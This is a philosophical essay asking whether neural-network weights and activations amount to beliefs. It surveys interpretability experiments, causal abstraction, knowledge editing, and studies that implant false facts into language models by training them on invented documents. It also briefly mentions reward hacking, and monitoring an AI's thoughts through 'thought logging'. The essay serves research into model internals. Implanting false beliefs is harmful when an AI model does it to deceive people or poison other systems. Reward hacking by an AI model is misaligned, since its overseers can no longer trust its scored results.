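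Ramsey also rejects the claim that activation patterns have content. He argues that a state which reliably responds to some condition and then causes something else is only a relay. This is an objection to Dretske, from whom Litch took her account of the fire robot. If Ramsey is right, a pattern does not mean fire just because it occurs when there is a fire and makes the robot retreat, and combining it with the weights would not help.

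In the opening chapter, *Demands on a representational theory*, Ramsey asks readers to imagine a theory that explains some mental ability without representations. It would presumably describe inner states that respond to inputs, and a mechanism that produces the right behaviour. But many cognitive scientists would say that the states represent the inputs and that the mechanism represents the system's know-how. He complains that the word "representation" has come to mean little more than "inner" or "causally relevant". He compares representations to the celestial spheres, which had held the stars in place as they circled the Earth. Copernicus kept the spheres even though the stars in his theory no longer moved.

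*The explanatory need for mental representations in cognitive science* (2003) replies to Ramsey's earlier article by distinguishing what a merely possible explanation of an ability needs from what the true explanation needs. A merely possible explanation, connectionist or not, can do without internal representations. The true explanation quite probably needs them, but nobody can show this just by considering the explanation's form.

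Others have tried to say what job a representation might do. Ward (2026) answers Ramsey's challenge for states that direct behaviour by proposing that such a state is a representation only if it can help to bring about an outcome through different sorts of behaviour. This recalls Evans's contrast between the man and the rat. O'Brien and Opie's later article *How do Connectionist Networks Compute* argues that weights can represent, drawing on an analysis of the weights in several simulated networks. O'Brien had earlier connected the landscape picture with a resemblance theory of content. If weights did resemble what they are about, as a family tree resembles the relations in a family, they might do the job that Ramsey accepts.

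### Explaining a response by one stored item

The philosopher Daniel Haybron argued in 2000 that we can explain what a network does by citing particular items of information stored in it. He distinguished distribution, where one item occupies many places, from superposition, where the same places hold many items. The scattered sentence in the word-processor example is distributed but not superpositional, so it can have effects of its own. Haybron concluded that any problem with citing single items comes from superposition, not distribution.

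He then developed Clark's account of causes to argue that superposition is not an obstacle either. In the rose and steak network, for example, the response to the rose would be the same without the steak memory but would disappear without the rose memory, so we can explain the response by citing the rose memory alone.

Explanations by stored information could turn out to be empty, like those that cite Smolensky's regions, which are defined by the very answers they are meant to explain. Haybron held that they are still informative. The best support for this view would be a stored item that affects responses about something else. If erasing "Dogs have legs" from Network A changed its answer about whether cats have legs, we would have learned something that did not follow from the definition of storage. An account based on Clark's still has to deal with the Clouseau example, since either of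 Clouseau's beliefs would have been enough to make him think that the butler was lying.

### Disputes about words and disputes about causes

Nobody in this debate denies that weights affect behaviour. O'Brien and Opie say that weights represent things tacitly, and Ramsey says that they only give a network dispositions, but they all expect the same network to behave the same way. Sprevak, reviewing Ramsey's book, reports that on Ramsey's view cognitive science could continue much as before if it talked about relays and dispositions instead of representations. So far, the disagreement is mostly about the word "representation".

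But Ramsey's claim that we would lose no explanations is about more than terminology, and it could be false. Suppose that whenever we taught a network that an unfamiliar animal had paws, it also began to answer that the animal had legs, and that this happened in many networks with very different weights. A list of each network's dispositions would not show what the networks had in common, but a generalisation about what we taught them would cover them all. By Woodward's standard, that generalisation would explain their answers, whatever we called the weights.

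The disagreement over whether every stored item is active in every response is about causes. We could investigate it by removing one item at a time from a network and seeing which responses change, and researchers have since tried to alter single facts in language models. Davies's question is also causal, but it can have a different answer from Haybron's. What the verb network has learned affects how it treats each verb, but no single factor causes its treatment of all four.

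Both sorts of dispute affect what we should say about a belief that is not in use. If Henry is asleep but has not forgotten about his car keys, what makes it true that he still believes they are in the refrigerator?

O'Brien and Opie would call the content of this belief potentially explicit. Henry's weights hold it because they would produce the right pattern if someone asked him about the keys. This explains how a weight state on Monday and an activation state on Tuesday can have the same content without any stored copy, since the weights have their content only through the patterns they can produce. But the ability to produce a pattern is not enough for belief, since Network A also has patterns for propositions it classifies as false. The ability to reach the right answer may not be enough either. Someone who knows the trick of adding up the digits can quickly work out that 7,311 is divisible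 by 3, but it would be odd to say they had believed it for years.

Extending Davies's test from tacit knowledge to belief means asking whether a single factor would help cause everything the belief could lead Henry to do, such as going to the refrigerator, telling his wife where the keys are, or expecting them to be cold. If so, that factor can exist while he sleeps. If these would depend on different sets of weights, saying that he has one belief only summarises what he would do.

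Ramsey would say that if Henry's memory is a network of this kind, Henry is disposed to find his keys but has no representation of where they are. Since Ramsey thinks common sense requires beliefs to be representations, it would follow that Henry has no belief about where they are. Ramsey considers whether the brain works this way an open empirical question. Someone who takes belief to be a pattern of actual and potential behaviour, as in the case of Rudolfo, could agree with Ramsey about the whole mechanism and still say that Henry believes the keys are in the refrigerator.

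On Haybron's view, the stored information explains nothing Henry does while he sleeps, but it can explain why he goes to the refrigerator for his keys when he wakes, provided he would have looked elsewhere without it. The causal-law criterion permits this, because it requires only that a token could take part in mental causal laws. But the token would have to be a state of the weights that affects where Henry looks for his keys, not just the whole weight table, which he also uses for everything else.

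## Activations in language models as candidates, 2024 to 2026

A language model that nobody is using is rather like the sleeping Henry. Its weights are in place, but it has no activations until it receives a prompt. Any occurrent beliefs it has must be among the activation states that the prompt produces. Experimenters can now read and overwrite those states in models that answer questions in ordinary language, to check whether the states have effects that fit their supposed contents.

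### Transitions in a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which divide text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and give each token a list of numbers called an embedding. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that each layer then changes these lists in two ways. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small feed-forward network processes each token's list separately. The model uses the last token's list at the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

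Let h(i, l) be the list for token i after layer l, and let W(l) be the weights of layer l. Then

h(i, l+1) = F(h(1, l), …, h(i, l); W(l+1))

The two-unit network applied the same weights at every step, so (1, 0) was always followed by the same state. A transformer has different weights at each layer, so the same list of numbers could have one effect at layer 5 and another at layer 20, even if no weight has changed. A law about activation states must therefore either mention the layer or group states from different layers by something they share. Such groupings are easier to find because each layer adds its results to the token's list of numbers (the "residual stream") instead of replacing it, so a pattern that one layer adds can stay readable for many layers.

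Transitions also occur from word to word. The formula for token i uses only tokens up to i, so adding a word doesn't change the earlier lists. Programs store numbers computed from these lists and use them, through attention, to compute the lists for later tokens. The other route is the text itself. An earlier token's list at the last layer can affect later words only through the word the program picked from it, and that choice is usually partly random.

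Stored activations always feed into a higher layer than the one they came from, so a chain of steps that never passes through the text can't be longer than the number of layers, however many words the model has produced. To continue a longer line of thought, the model has to write part of it down. Some mental laws about a language model might therefore connect one activation state directly with another, while others would include the model's written words as a step in between, as when a person works out a sum on paper.

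### From patterns to judgements

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, propose that a language model's activations refer to things in the world and can be true or false. They argue that activations meet five of the conditions that philosophers have suggested for representation: activations carry information about the world, cause behaviour, take part in familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a selection process, namely training.

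Their main example is Othello-GPT, a model that other researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Those researchers then trained probes, which are small separate networks, to predict from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong 1.7% of the time.

A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use the information. The activations might just preserve the list of moves, and a powerful enough probe could learn the rules and reconstruct the board from that list. So the researchers edited the activations so that the probes read off a different board, and the model's moves changed to suit it. This supports a generalisation over contents: the model tends to make moves that are legal on the board it represents. The generalisation covers many positions, including some that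 the moves so far could not have produced. But the model uses its representation of the board only to choose moves, so this generalisation falls far short of the many connected laws that Litch required. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models have beliefs and desires, because they find the evidence about stable dispositions to act inconclusive.

Herrmann and Levinstein ask what it would take for an activation pattern to be a belief. We can test people's beliefs by offering them a choice of bets and seeing which they prefer. But a language model can't collect winnings, and it is unclear whether it would care about money. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking inside the model for a representation of truth, a kind of internal tag that marks a sentence as true or false and helps determine the output.

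In Network A, a hidden pattern showed only which proposition the network was processing. Such a pattern would be closer to a belief if it also marked the proposition as true.

Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards for the tag, which it can meet to varying degrees. Accuracy requires the tag to match the truth for sentences the model should be able to judge. Coherence requires the tags on different sentences to be consistent, so that a sentence and its negation aren't both tagged as true. Uniformity requires the model to mark truth in the same way across subjects, and use requires the tag to affect the model's output.

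Use is the standard closest to the causal-law criterion, since a representation with no effects could still be accurate and coherent. Uniformity matters too, because if a model marked truths about cities in one way and truths about animals in another, no single law about activations would cover everything it represents as true. Herrmann and Levinstein also want the representation to be useful to us, and would not count one that we couldn't interpret or measure. That is sensible for a measurement method but an odd condition on belief, because a creature's beliefs don't depend on whether anyone can read them.

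Chalmers sets a more ambitious goal called thought logging, in which a system would record all of an AI's most relevant propositional attitudes over time. He points out that the system would have to identify propositions as well as active concepts. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. The system would also have to identify the model's attitude to each proposition, since the model might believe it, have it as a goal, or merely suppose it for the sake of argument. Chalmers also suggests that "judgement" is a better word than "belief" for an attitude active at a given moment. On that usage, even a complete log of a model's activations would contain its judgements but not its beliefs.

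### Dallas, Texas and Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports the best-known experiment on reasoning inside a language model. The model was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answers "Austin". A person would probably think of Texas first. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

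Single units in such a model usually respond to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a replacement model whose parts, called features, are easier to interpret. It has 30 million features, only a few of them active at a time, and approximately reproduces the original's activations. The researchers labelled features by looking at the texts that activate them, grouped features with related meanings, and traced which groups promoted which others. In the resulting diagram, "Dallas" features promoted "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote the answer "Austin". The "Dallas" features also promoted "Austin" directly, so the model used both the two-step route and a shortcut.

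The diagram describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the diagram by changing activations in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for saying a capital, and the model then named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for saying a capital made the model give answers that weren't capitals. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, which they had found with a similar question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

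This swap is an intervention in Woodward's sense, and the result is what a mental causal law would lead us to expect. When the researchers inserted California, the model answered Sacramento, which is a different content related to the inserted one. The generalisation would be that when the model represents a state and has to name a capital, it names the capital of that state. The researchers made several such swaps, and the replacements that weren't US states needed a stronger intervention to change the answer. On Woodward's account, a generalisation that holds more easily for some contents than for others can still explain, though less well.

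The researchers chose the labels and groups before they measured the effects of their changes. That helps with the grouping problem, because they didn't choose the groups to make the law come out true. But some of the agreement between the diagram and the tests was built in. Their technique holds the changed features fixed up to a certain layer, so direct effects before that layer are bound to match the diagram. The researchers rightly give most weight to the model's actual answers.

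By Chalmers's standard, it is unclear whether the Texas features are an active concept of Texas or part of a judgement that Dallas is in Texas. The swap doesn't settle this. Afterwards, the Dallas features were still present alongside features for California, but the model might have been representing that Dallas is in California or just looking up the capital of whichever state was active.

In another experiment in the same study, the model wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, and features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break before it. When the researchers suppressed these features and activated one for "green", the likely last word changed, but only if they intervened at the line break. The features therefore influenced the last word through stored activations and the words in between. This state looks more like an intention than a belief, since the model seems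 to have settled on an ending and then written towards it. The researchers found such features in about half of the poems they examined.

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their method for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call their examples "existence proofs". The model may also have made regular transitions between contents on the other prompts, where the method could have missed them. The Dallas case therefore shows that such transitions can happen in a language model, but not that they usually do.

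### From one question to many

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) extends the Dallas case to 50 questions about state capitals in another model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the model's own units instead of a replacement model. The experimenters found small sets of units for the separate steps and multiplied their activations by a chosen factor to see how the answers changed. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar intermediate step in a model trained on two-step questions. The experimenters could read the intermediate item from the activations at the word for the first relation by layer 5, and the second step came later.

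But models often fail to take these steps. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested what may be the simplest two-step question, which in effect asks for the birth year of a person born in the same year as someone else. The model had to answer at once, without writing down the person in between. Most of the models did little better than guessing. Only the largest, with 8 billion weights and a trillion tokens of training text, began to do better, and adding 500 tokens of other text removed most of their advantage. The leading models are far larger, and the paper predicts that larger models will improve. Still, in small models, a law that connects "the state is Texas" with "the capital is Austin" may hold only for well-rehearsed facts.

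Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, shows that an intervention can mislead researchers about what units represent. In a small model that was answering questions about capitals, setting 12 chosen units to zero reduced its preference for the right answer over a wrong one by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random units had almost no effect. The chosen units also mattered for rephrased and new questions. But when Yavuz gave them the values they had taken for a different capital, nothing changed, and their activations were nearly the same for every question. The model needed these units to be active, but they carried no detectable information about the capital.

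So removing a state is a poor test of its content. A better test is to replace it with a state that has different content, as in the swap of Texas for California.

Yavuz used replacement in a second study, with chains of two facts such as *The Lion King* to Simba to Scar. Three small models answered nearly all the single-fact questions correctly but only about half of the two-step questions. For the chains that a model answered correctly, Yavuz took 12 units and replaced their activations with those from when the model answered the first step alone ("Simba"). Yavuz then searched all 4,096 subsets of the 12 units for smaller sets that had the same effect.

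| Model | Two-step questions answered, of 20 | Chains tested | Chains where the model came to prefer the first-step answer | Of these, chains where two separate subsets each did it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 12 | 11 | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 12 | 11 | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 11 | 10 | 8 | 7 |

Random units never had this effect. But the result is less like an inference than the Dallas case. The Dallas experimenters inserted California and got Sacramento, whereas Yavuz inserted activations from a question whose answer was Simba and got Simba. Activations from an unrelated chain also caused much of the loss of the right answer, so part of the effect was disruption. The 12 units worked for rephrasings of the same question but much less well for other chains, so each set supports a generalisation about one question, not about two-step questions in general.

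In many chains, two groups with no units in common were each enough to change the preferred answer. A law about the content of these states could therefore hold even if no law about a particular group of units did, because the same content could have more than one bearer at once. (Yavuz identified the separate groups from the probabilities of the two answers and did not check what each group made the model write.)

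None of these experiments changed any weights. Litch had argued that activation patterns lead to one another in a law-like way only relative to the weights, and the experiments don't contradict her. But something like the generalisation about states and capitals seems to hold for both Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1, which have different weights and different numbers of units. If so, the generalisation doesn't need to mention either model's weights, and having suitable weights could be a background condition. Experimenters still had to find the relevant activation states separately in each model.

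### Concepts inserted into activations

In another group of experiments, researchers insert a concept into a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded a model's activations just before it responded to a request to talk about a word, such as "bread", and subtracted the average activations for other words. The difference is a list of numbers that stands for bread, at least in the sense that adding it to the model's activations makes the model more likely to talk about bread.

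Lindsey then told the model that he might inject a "thought" into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model said it had detected something before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. A model that mentioned the concept first could have inferred the injection from its own words. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models he tested, succeeded in about 20% of trials when the injection used the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the ordinary versions of the models never claimed to detect one.

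The model usually failed to report weak injections. Strong ones could dominate its output, so that it said it saw a speck of dust instead of reporting a thought about dust. On one trial, after Lindsey injected "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and then remarked that the ocean was calm. It did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

To test whether injections just make a model more likely to answer yes, Lindsey tried them with unrelated questions to which the answer was no. He found no increase in yes answers. He also tested whether the model answers yes because doing so lets it talk about the concept. He asked it to talk about any concept if it detected nothing, so that it could talk about the injected one either way. The success rate was 18%, about the same as before.

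The causal-law criterion requires us to separate a model's report that there is an injected thought from its report of what the thought is about. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, did this with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen and Llama. At the best layers, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of its coherent answers and Llama in 32%. Qwen named the right concept in no more than 14%, and Llama in no more than 13%.

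Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models had partial access to the content of the injected state, we would expect wrong guesses to be close to it, such as "sea" for "ocean". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. They attribute right answers about the content to the injection's ordinary tendency to make a model talk about the concept. In support, they found that right answers became much rarer if the injection stopped before the model began to reply.

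They also report that, in controls, Qwen under injection sometimes said that it felt as though it had hands (29% of the time at one setting) or that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow (16%). It detected real injections at the same layer more often, so a readiness to agree to strange suggestions doesn't fully explain detection, though it probably plays some part.

If Lederman and Mahowald are right, detection does not meet the criterion. "An unusual activation state leads to a report of an injected thought" is a causal generalisation that survives interventions, but it would hold whatever the state was about, just as the soprano's note would break the glass whatever the words meant. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) supports this picture with the finding that injected states turn towards a single direction associated with detection as they pass through successive layers,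 whichever concept they began as. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) likewise found that three models could identify, more often than chance, which of ten positions in a text contained an injected concept, a task that requires information about where the concept is but not what it is.

Naming the concept does depend on content, since injecting "bread" leads to talk of bread and "ocean" to talk of the ocean. This generalisation covers hundreds of concepts, but it connects each content only with a word for the same content, as an echo does. A belief about bread would also have to lead to other beliefs, or to actions that make sense given a desire.

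Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to this. He made it look as though the model had answered "bread" where the word made no sense, then asked whether it had meant to. The model usually said it was an accident. When he injected the concept of bread into its activations before that point, the model tended to accept the word as intended. Here an earlier state affects what the model later says about its own action, and the effect makes sense because the state and the word have the same content. People judge whether they meant to say something in a similar way, by whether it fits what they were thinking. Litch would still want to see the state have other effects.

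An injected state can also have effects later in the conversation. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that models can detect an injection that ended before they produced any words. The models wrote nothing while the injection was active, so the information must have reached their answers through stored activations rather than their own text.

### When any algorithm fits any network

The claim that a network reasons from Dallas to Texas to Austin means that a simple procedure describes what happens among its activations. The theory of causal abstraction makes such claims precise. Goodman, Potts, Icard and several co-authors present it as a foundation for research on how networks work inside. Roughly, a procedure is a causal abstraction of a network if the network's states can be mapped to the procedure's steps so that changing a state has the same effect as changing the corresponding step.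 If the steps have contents, such as "the state is Texas", the procedure is a set of mental causal laws or something close to one.

In practice, researchers run the network on one input, copy part of its activation state into a run on another input, and see whether the output is what the procedure predicts. The share of correct predictions is the interchange intervention accuracy. A made-up network that has memorised four answers shows how a high score can mislead:

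| City in the question | Hidden state | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 1 | Austin |
| Houston | 2 | Austin |
| Oakland | 3 | Sacramento |
| Fresno | 4 | Sacramento |

If we map states 1 and 2 to "Texas" and states 3 and 4 to "California", every swap gives the predicted answer, so the accuracy is 100%. For example, copying state 3 into a run on Dallas produces "Sacramento". But the network has a separate state for each city and none for Texas. Mapping the four states to the four cities also gives an accuracy of 100%.

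The Dallas experiment avoids this problem. The researchers replaced only the features for Texas and left those for Dallas active. They also had independent evidence of what the features were about, from other texts that activated them.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the problem is general. If we allow maps of any complexity, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction, in the sense that researchers normally test, of every network that meets five conditions:

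- There are no more possible inputs than there are whole numbers.
- At every layer, different inputs produce different activation states.
- At every layer, some activation state would produce any given output.
- The order of the algorithm's steps can be matched to the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

The proof starts from the second condition, under which an activation state identifies the input that produced it. A complicated enough map can therefore work out the input and calculate what each step of the algorithm would give. By the third condition, it can also translate any change to a step into an activation state that produces the right output. The map itself then carries out all of the algorithm's computation, which was also the worry about the Othello probe.

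In one experiment, the task was to complete a sentence about one person giving something to another by naming the recipient. Sutter and colleagues found maps with 100% accuracy even for language models with random weights, which can't do the task. So for this task, a map's accuracy did not show whether the network had learned anything.

The maps did worse on sentences with names absent from their training data. This suggests requiring that a map work on new cases. A map that does so gives us some reason to think that its groups are projectable, while one that works only for the cases used to construct it is like the drawer whose contents have nothing in common. Sutter and colleagues agree that generalisation should matter, but note that their complicated maps did generalise to new inputs in other experiments.

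Another remedy is to allow only simple maps, usually linear ones, which treat a content as a direction in the space of activations. With linear maps, the accuracy for the largest model rose only as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but admit that they can't justify preferring linear maps in general, and they think there is strong evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reported in 2025 that nobody had yet found a non-linear state with a known causal role of this kind in a large pretrained language model, though examples existed in small networks.

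Litch's account of laws includes a preference for simplicity. A psychology that needs an enormous code book to specify which activation states count as "Texas" is not simple, even if its law about Texas is short. The causal-law criterion therefore depends heavily on the simplicity requirement, which keeps the theorem from making it trivial. Litch never said how to measure simplicity or how much of it to trade for accuracy, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to do so.

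### Rival explanations of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) describe another problem, besides complicated maps, in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They studied networks small enough for a computer to check every explanation of a given type. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. It had learned XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

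There are several ways to compute XOR. One procedure checks that at least one input is on and that they are not both on. Another checks for the first input without the second, or the second without the first. The steps of the two procedures have different contents, so a hidden unit that means "at least one input is on" under the first could not mean the same under the second.

The researchers first looked for parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own. They found 85, and each had on average about 536 consistent interpretations of its units. Then they started from two procedures and looked for places in the network where swapping activations had exactly the predicted effects. They found 159, including some for each procedure. Larger networks had more explanations of both types. When the researchers increased the hidden layers from two units to five, the typical number of interpretations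 rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network they tested had exactly one.

Litch's account of laws allows two rival psychologies to be true of the same creature, so a state can still be mental if there is a second good explanation. As Méloux and colleagues point out, physicists accept something similar in classical mechanics, which has two formulations that posit different things and make the same predictions. But it would be strange if a single state were the belief that at least one input is on according to one explanation, and the belief that only the first is on according to another, with no reason to prefer either explanation. The network would then have more than one set of psychological laws but no definite beliefs.

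When Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. Litch's requirement of many connected laws would lead us to expect this, because an interpretation of a state has to fit everything the state does, and fewer interpretations fit a state with more uses. Language models do far more than compute four functions, and Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might not carry over to them, though they think someone would have to show why. However, they found 3,209 valid subnetworks in the last few layers of a larger network that recognised handwritten digits.

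Work from 2026 has not settled the matter. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), a given network can generally be mapped to a given simpler description of it in more than one way. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even when a procedure and a network agree under all the matching interventions, we may not be able to tell where the network represents each step. It favours a stricter definition that assigns every step its own block of the network's variables.

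On the other side, *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that an existing algorithm can recover a causal abstraction of a system without starting from a hypothesis about how the system works. The proof assumes that many of the system's small parts do similar jobs, so that a few hidden factors can summarise them. The paper tests the algorithm on simulated systems with known answers and on a network that does arithmetic. If the method worked for language models, it would help solve the grouping problem, because the groups would come from the network's causal structure rather than a researcher's guess. Researchers would still have to find out what the groups were about.

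## Weights in language models as candidates, 2022 to 2026

Only a language model's weights persist between prompts, so any standing beliefs it has must be stored in them. Since 2022, researchers have tried to put new "facts" into models by changing the weights, then checked what else changed. A stored item would be a good candidate for a belief if it led to answers and conclusions that fit its content, and if experimenters could add or remove it without disturbing other stored items.

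### Editing a single fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where a model recalls a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the right continuation is "Seattle". Adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. They kept the noise but restored one activation state at a time. Restoring the state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, raised the probability by 8.7 points on average, and most of this effect ran through the feed-forward networks in the middle layers.

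This procedure, called causal tracing, changes only activations. To test whether the weights of those networks hold the facts, Meng and colleagues devised an edit called ROME. It treats one weight table W as a memory that turns one list of activation values, the key k, into another list, the value v. The key is the list that the subject's name usually produces. For the value, they searched for a list that would make the model say the Space Needle is in Paris. Apart from a correction that protects other stored items, the edit is

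W_new = W + (v − Wk) kᵀ / |k|²

Here Wk is what the memory returned before the change, and |k|² is the sum of the squares of the values in k. The product (v − Wk) kᵀ is a table whose entry in row i, column j is the i-th value of v − Wk times the j-th value of k. Multiplying the new table by k gives Wk + (v − Wk), which is v.

The rose and steak network from 1986 follows the same formula. Here k is the sight of the rose and v is its smell. If all sixteen weights start at zero, the formula gives the rose table, and applying it again to the steak adds the steak table. A ROME edit thus adds the same kind of memory that early connectionist networks stored, but to a table that already holds many others. On 10,000 test facts, editing raised the share of desired answers from 22.2% to 99.8%.

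In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that ROME's success does not depend on changing the weights that held the old fact. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, and tried editing each fact at nine layers. At layer 6, ROME's usual target, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a stronger trace there (correlation −0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

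Part of the reason is that tracing had little variation left to predict, since the average edit score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer's weights can hold a fact, but not that they held the old one. The new entry may just override whatever the other layers contribute.

Researchers then asked whether an edited fact has the consequences it should. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists several tests, including MQuAKE and RippleEdits, which check whether a change spreads to related facts. According to *ALOE* (2026), edits can disturb other facts about the same subject and fail to update facts that the new one implies.

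Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, used a much simpler test. In one example, an edit makes a model say that the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux is English. Asked to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", the edited model still answers "English", although any other language would have been correct. All nine editing methods they tried failed in this way on all four of their datasets. A model edited with the statement that her mother tongue is *not* English also answered "English". Every method did much worse when the model was asked whether the new statement was true or false than when the answer was the edited word itself.

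These edits seem to have linked a name to a word without storing the proposition that connects them. Someone who believed that Darrieux's mother tongue is English would reject the statement that it is not, and an association between the two words isn't enough to produce that rejection. The result counts against editing in particular only if models handle negation better for facts they learned in ordinary training.

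### Training on documents from a false world

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared such edits with two other ways of giving a model a false fact. They used 24 false facts, from plausible news to obvious errors about the physical world, and usually inserted them one at a time into Llama 3.3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights.

The first method was a prompt. For each fact, the experimenters had another model write 20 persuasive prompts and kept the most effective one. The second was AlphaEdit, a successor to ROME. The third was to train the model on about 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, from a world in which the fact is true. The documents totaled about 20 million tokens, and the experimenters mixed them with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

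They then tested the false fact that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F by asking the model for code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and a rough estimate of a bakery's equipment budget. The budget depends on how hot the ovens run because heat affects how fast they wear out. A second model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one. Both prompting and training on documents usually produced answers that fitted the false fact, except when practical tasks involved the most blatant falsehoods. AlphaEdit mostly failed to produce such answers.

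The experimenters challenged each model by telling it that it had learned something false and should answer from first principles, asking it to find the error in a text that stated the false fact, and having another model argue against it for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the false fact, while trained models usually kept it. Longer reasoning made little difference. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B with six false facts, the model changed its position during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

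Slocum and colleagues also examined activations, using ordinary truth probes trained on general knowledge. In both prompted models and models trained on documents, the probes usually classed the false facts as true and the correct ones as false. So an activation state that marks a statement as true can occur even when the model will soon abandon the statement. For a stricter test, they put 20 false and 20 true facts into a smaller model and trained probes to tell the false from the true, always testing on a fact left out of the training.

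| Kind of false fact | Example | Did the stricter probes detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No |
| Event before that date | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join LIV Golf in 2022 | In two cases out of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Yes |
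| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

The probes may have detected quirks of the invented documents, which used words of surprise unusually often, rather than disbelief. But models trained on the blatant errors also behaved inconsistently. One trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, then correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

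The models acquired these "beliefs" very differently from people in one respect. When the experimenters added a notice to every document saying that it was false, the training worked about as well as before, except when the claim was blatantly false. A person who read 40,000 documents with that label would presumably not believe them. However, when the experimenters trained a model on conversations in which it was told to pretend that a claim was true, the model did not treat the claim as true once those instructions were removed. Information can therefore enter the weights without becoming anything like a belief, depending on the attitude the model learns to take towards it.

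Other experiments found weaker effects. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis shifted a model's answers to direct questions but not its behaviour in related tasks. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as compatible with good behaviour. The training was meant to keep the model from misbehaving more widely if it later learned to reward hack, but it did not work.

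### How much of the 1990 demand this meets

Ramsey, Stich and Garon required beliefs to have content, to be gained or lost separately, and to act separately as causes. The implanted facts fit the first requirement well. When a false belief about oven temperature changes a model's estimate of a repair budget, the effect makes sense only given what the belief is about.

These experiments also help answer the complaint that networks holding the same belief have nothing in common. Slocum and colleagues put six of the facts into models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, ranging from one billion to 72 billion weights, and the larger models held them at least as firmly as the smaller ones. A generalisation about what the documents said covers all these models, which no list of weights does. By Woodward's standard, this generalisation explains the models' answers, which is evidence against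 Ramsey's later claim that explanations would lose nothing if people stopped calling weights representations. However, the tests across families used mostly direct questions, so the evidence that models draw more distant conclusions from the facts comes mainly from one model.

It is less clear that a single stored item produces all these effects. When Slocum and colleagues replaced the varied documents with paraphrases of one description, the model answered direct questions about as well but did much worse on indirect ones. They suggest that variety forces the model to integrate the fact with the other information it has learned. But varied documents also state more of the fact's consequences, and the model may have learned some of those separately. In that case the belief would fail Davies's test, which requires all the responses to have a common cause.

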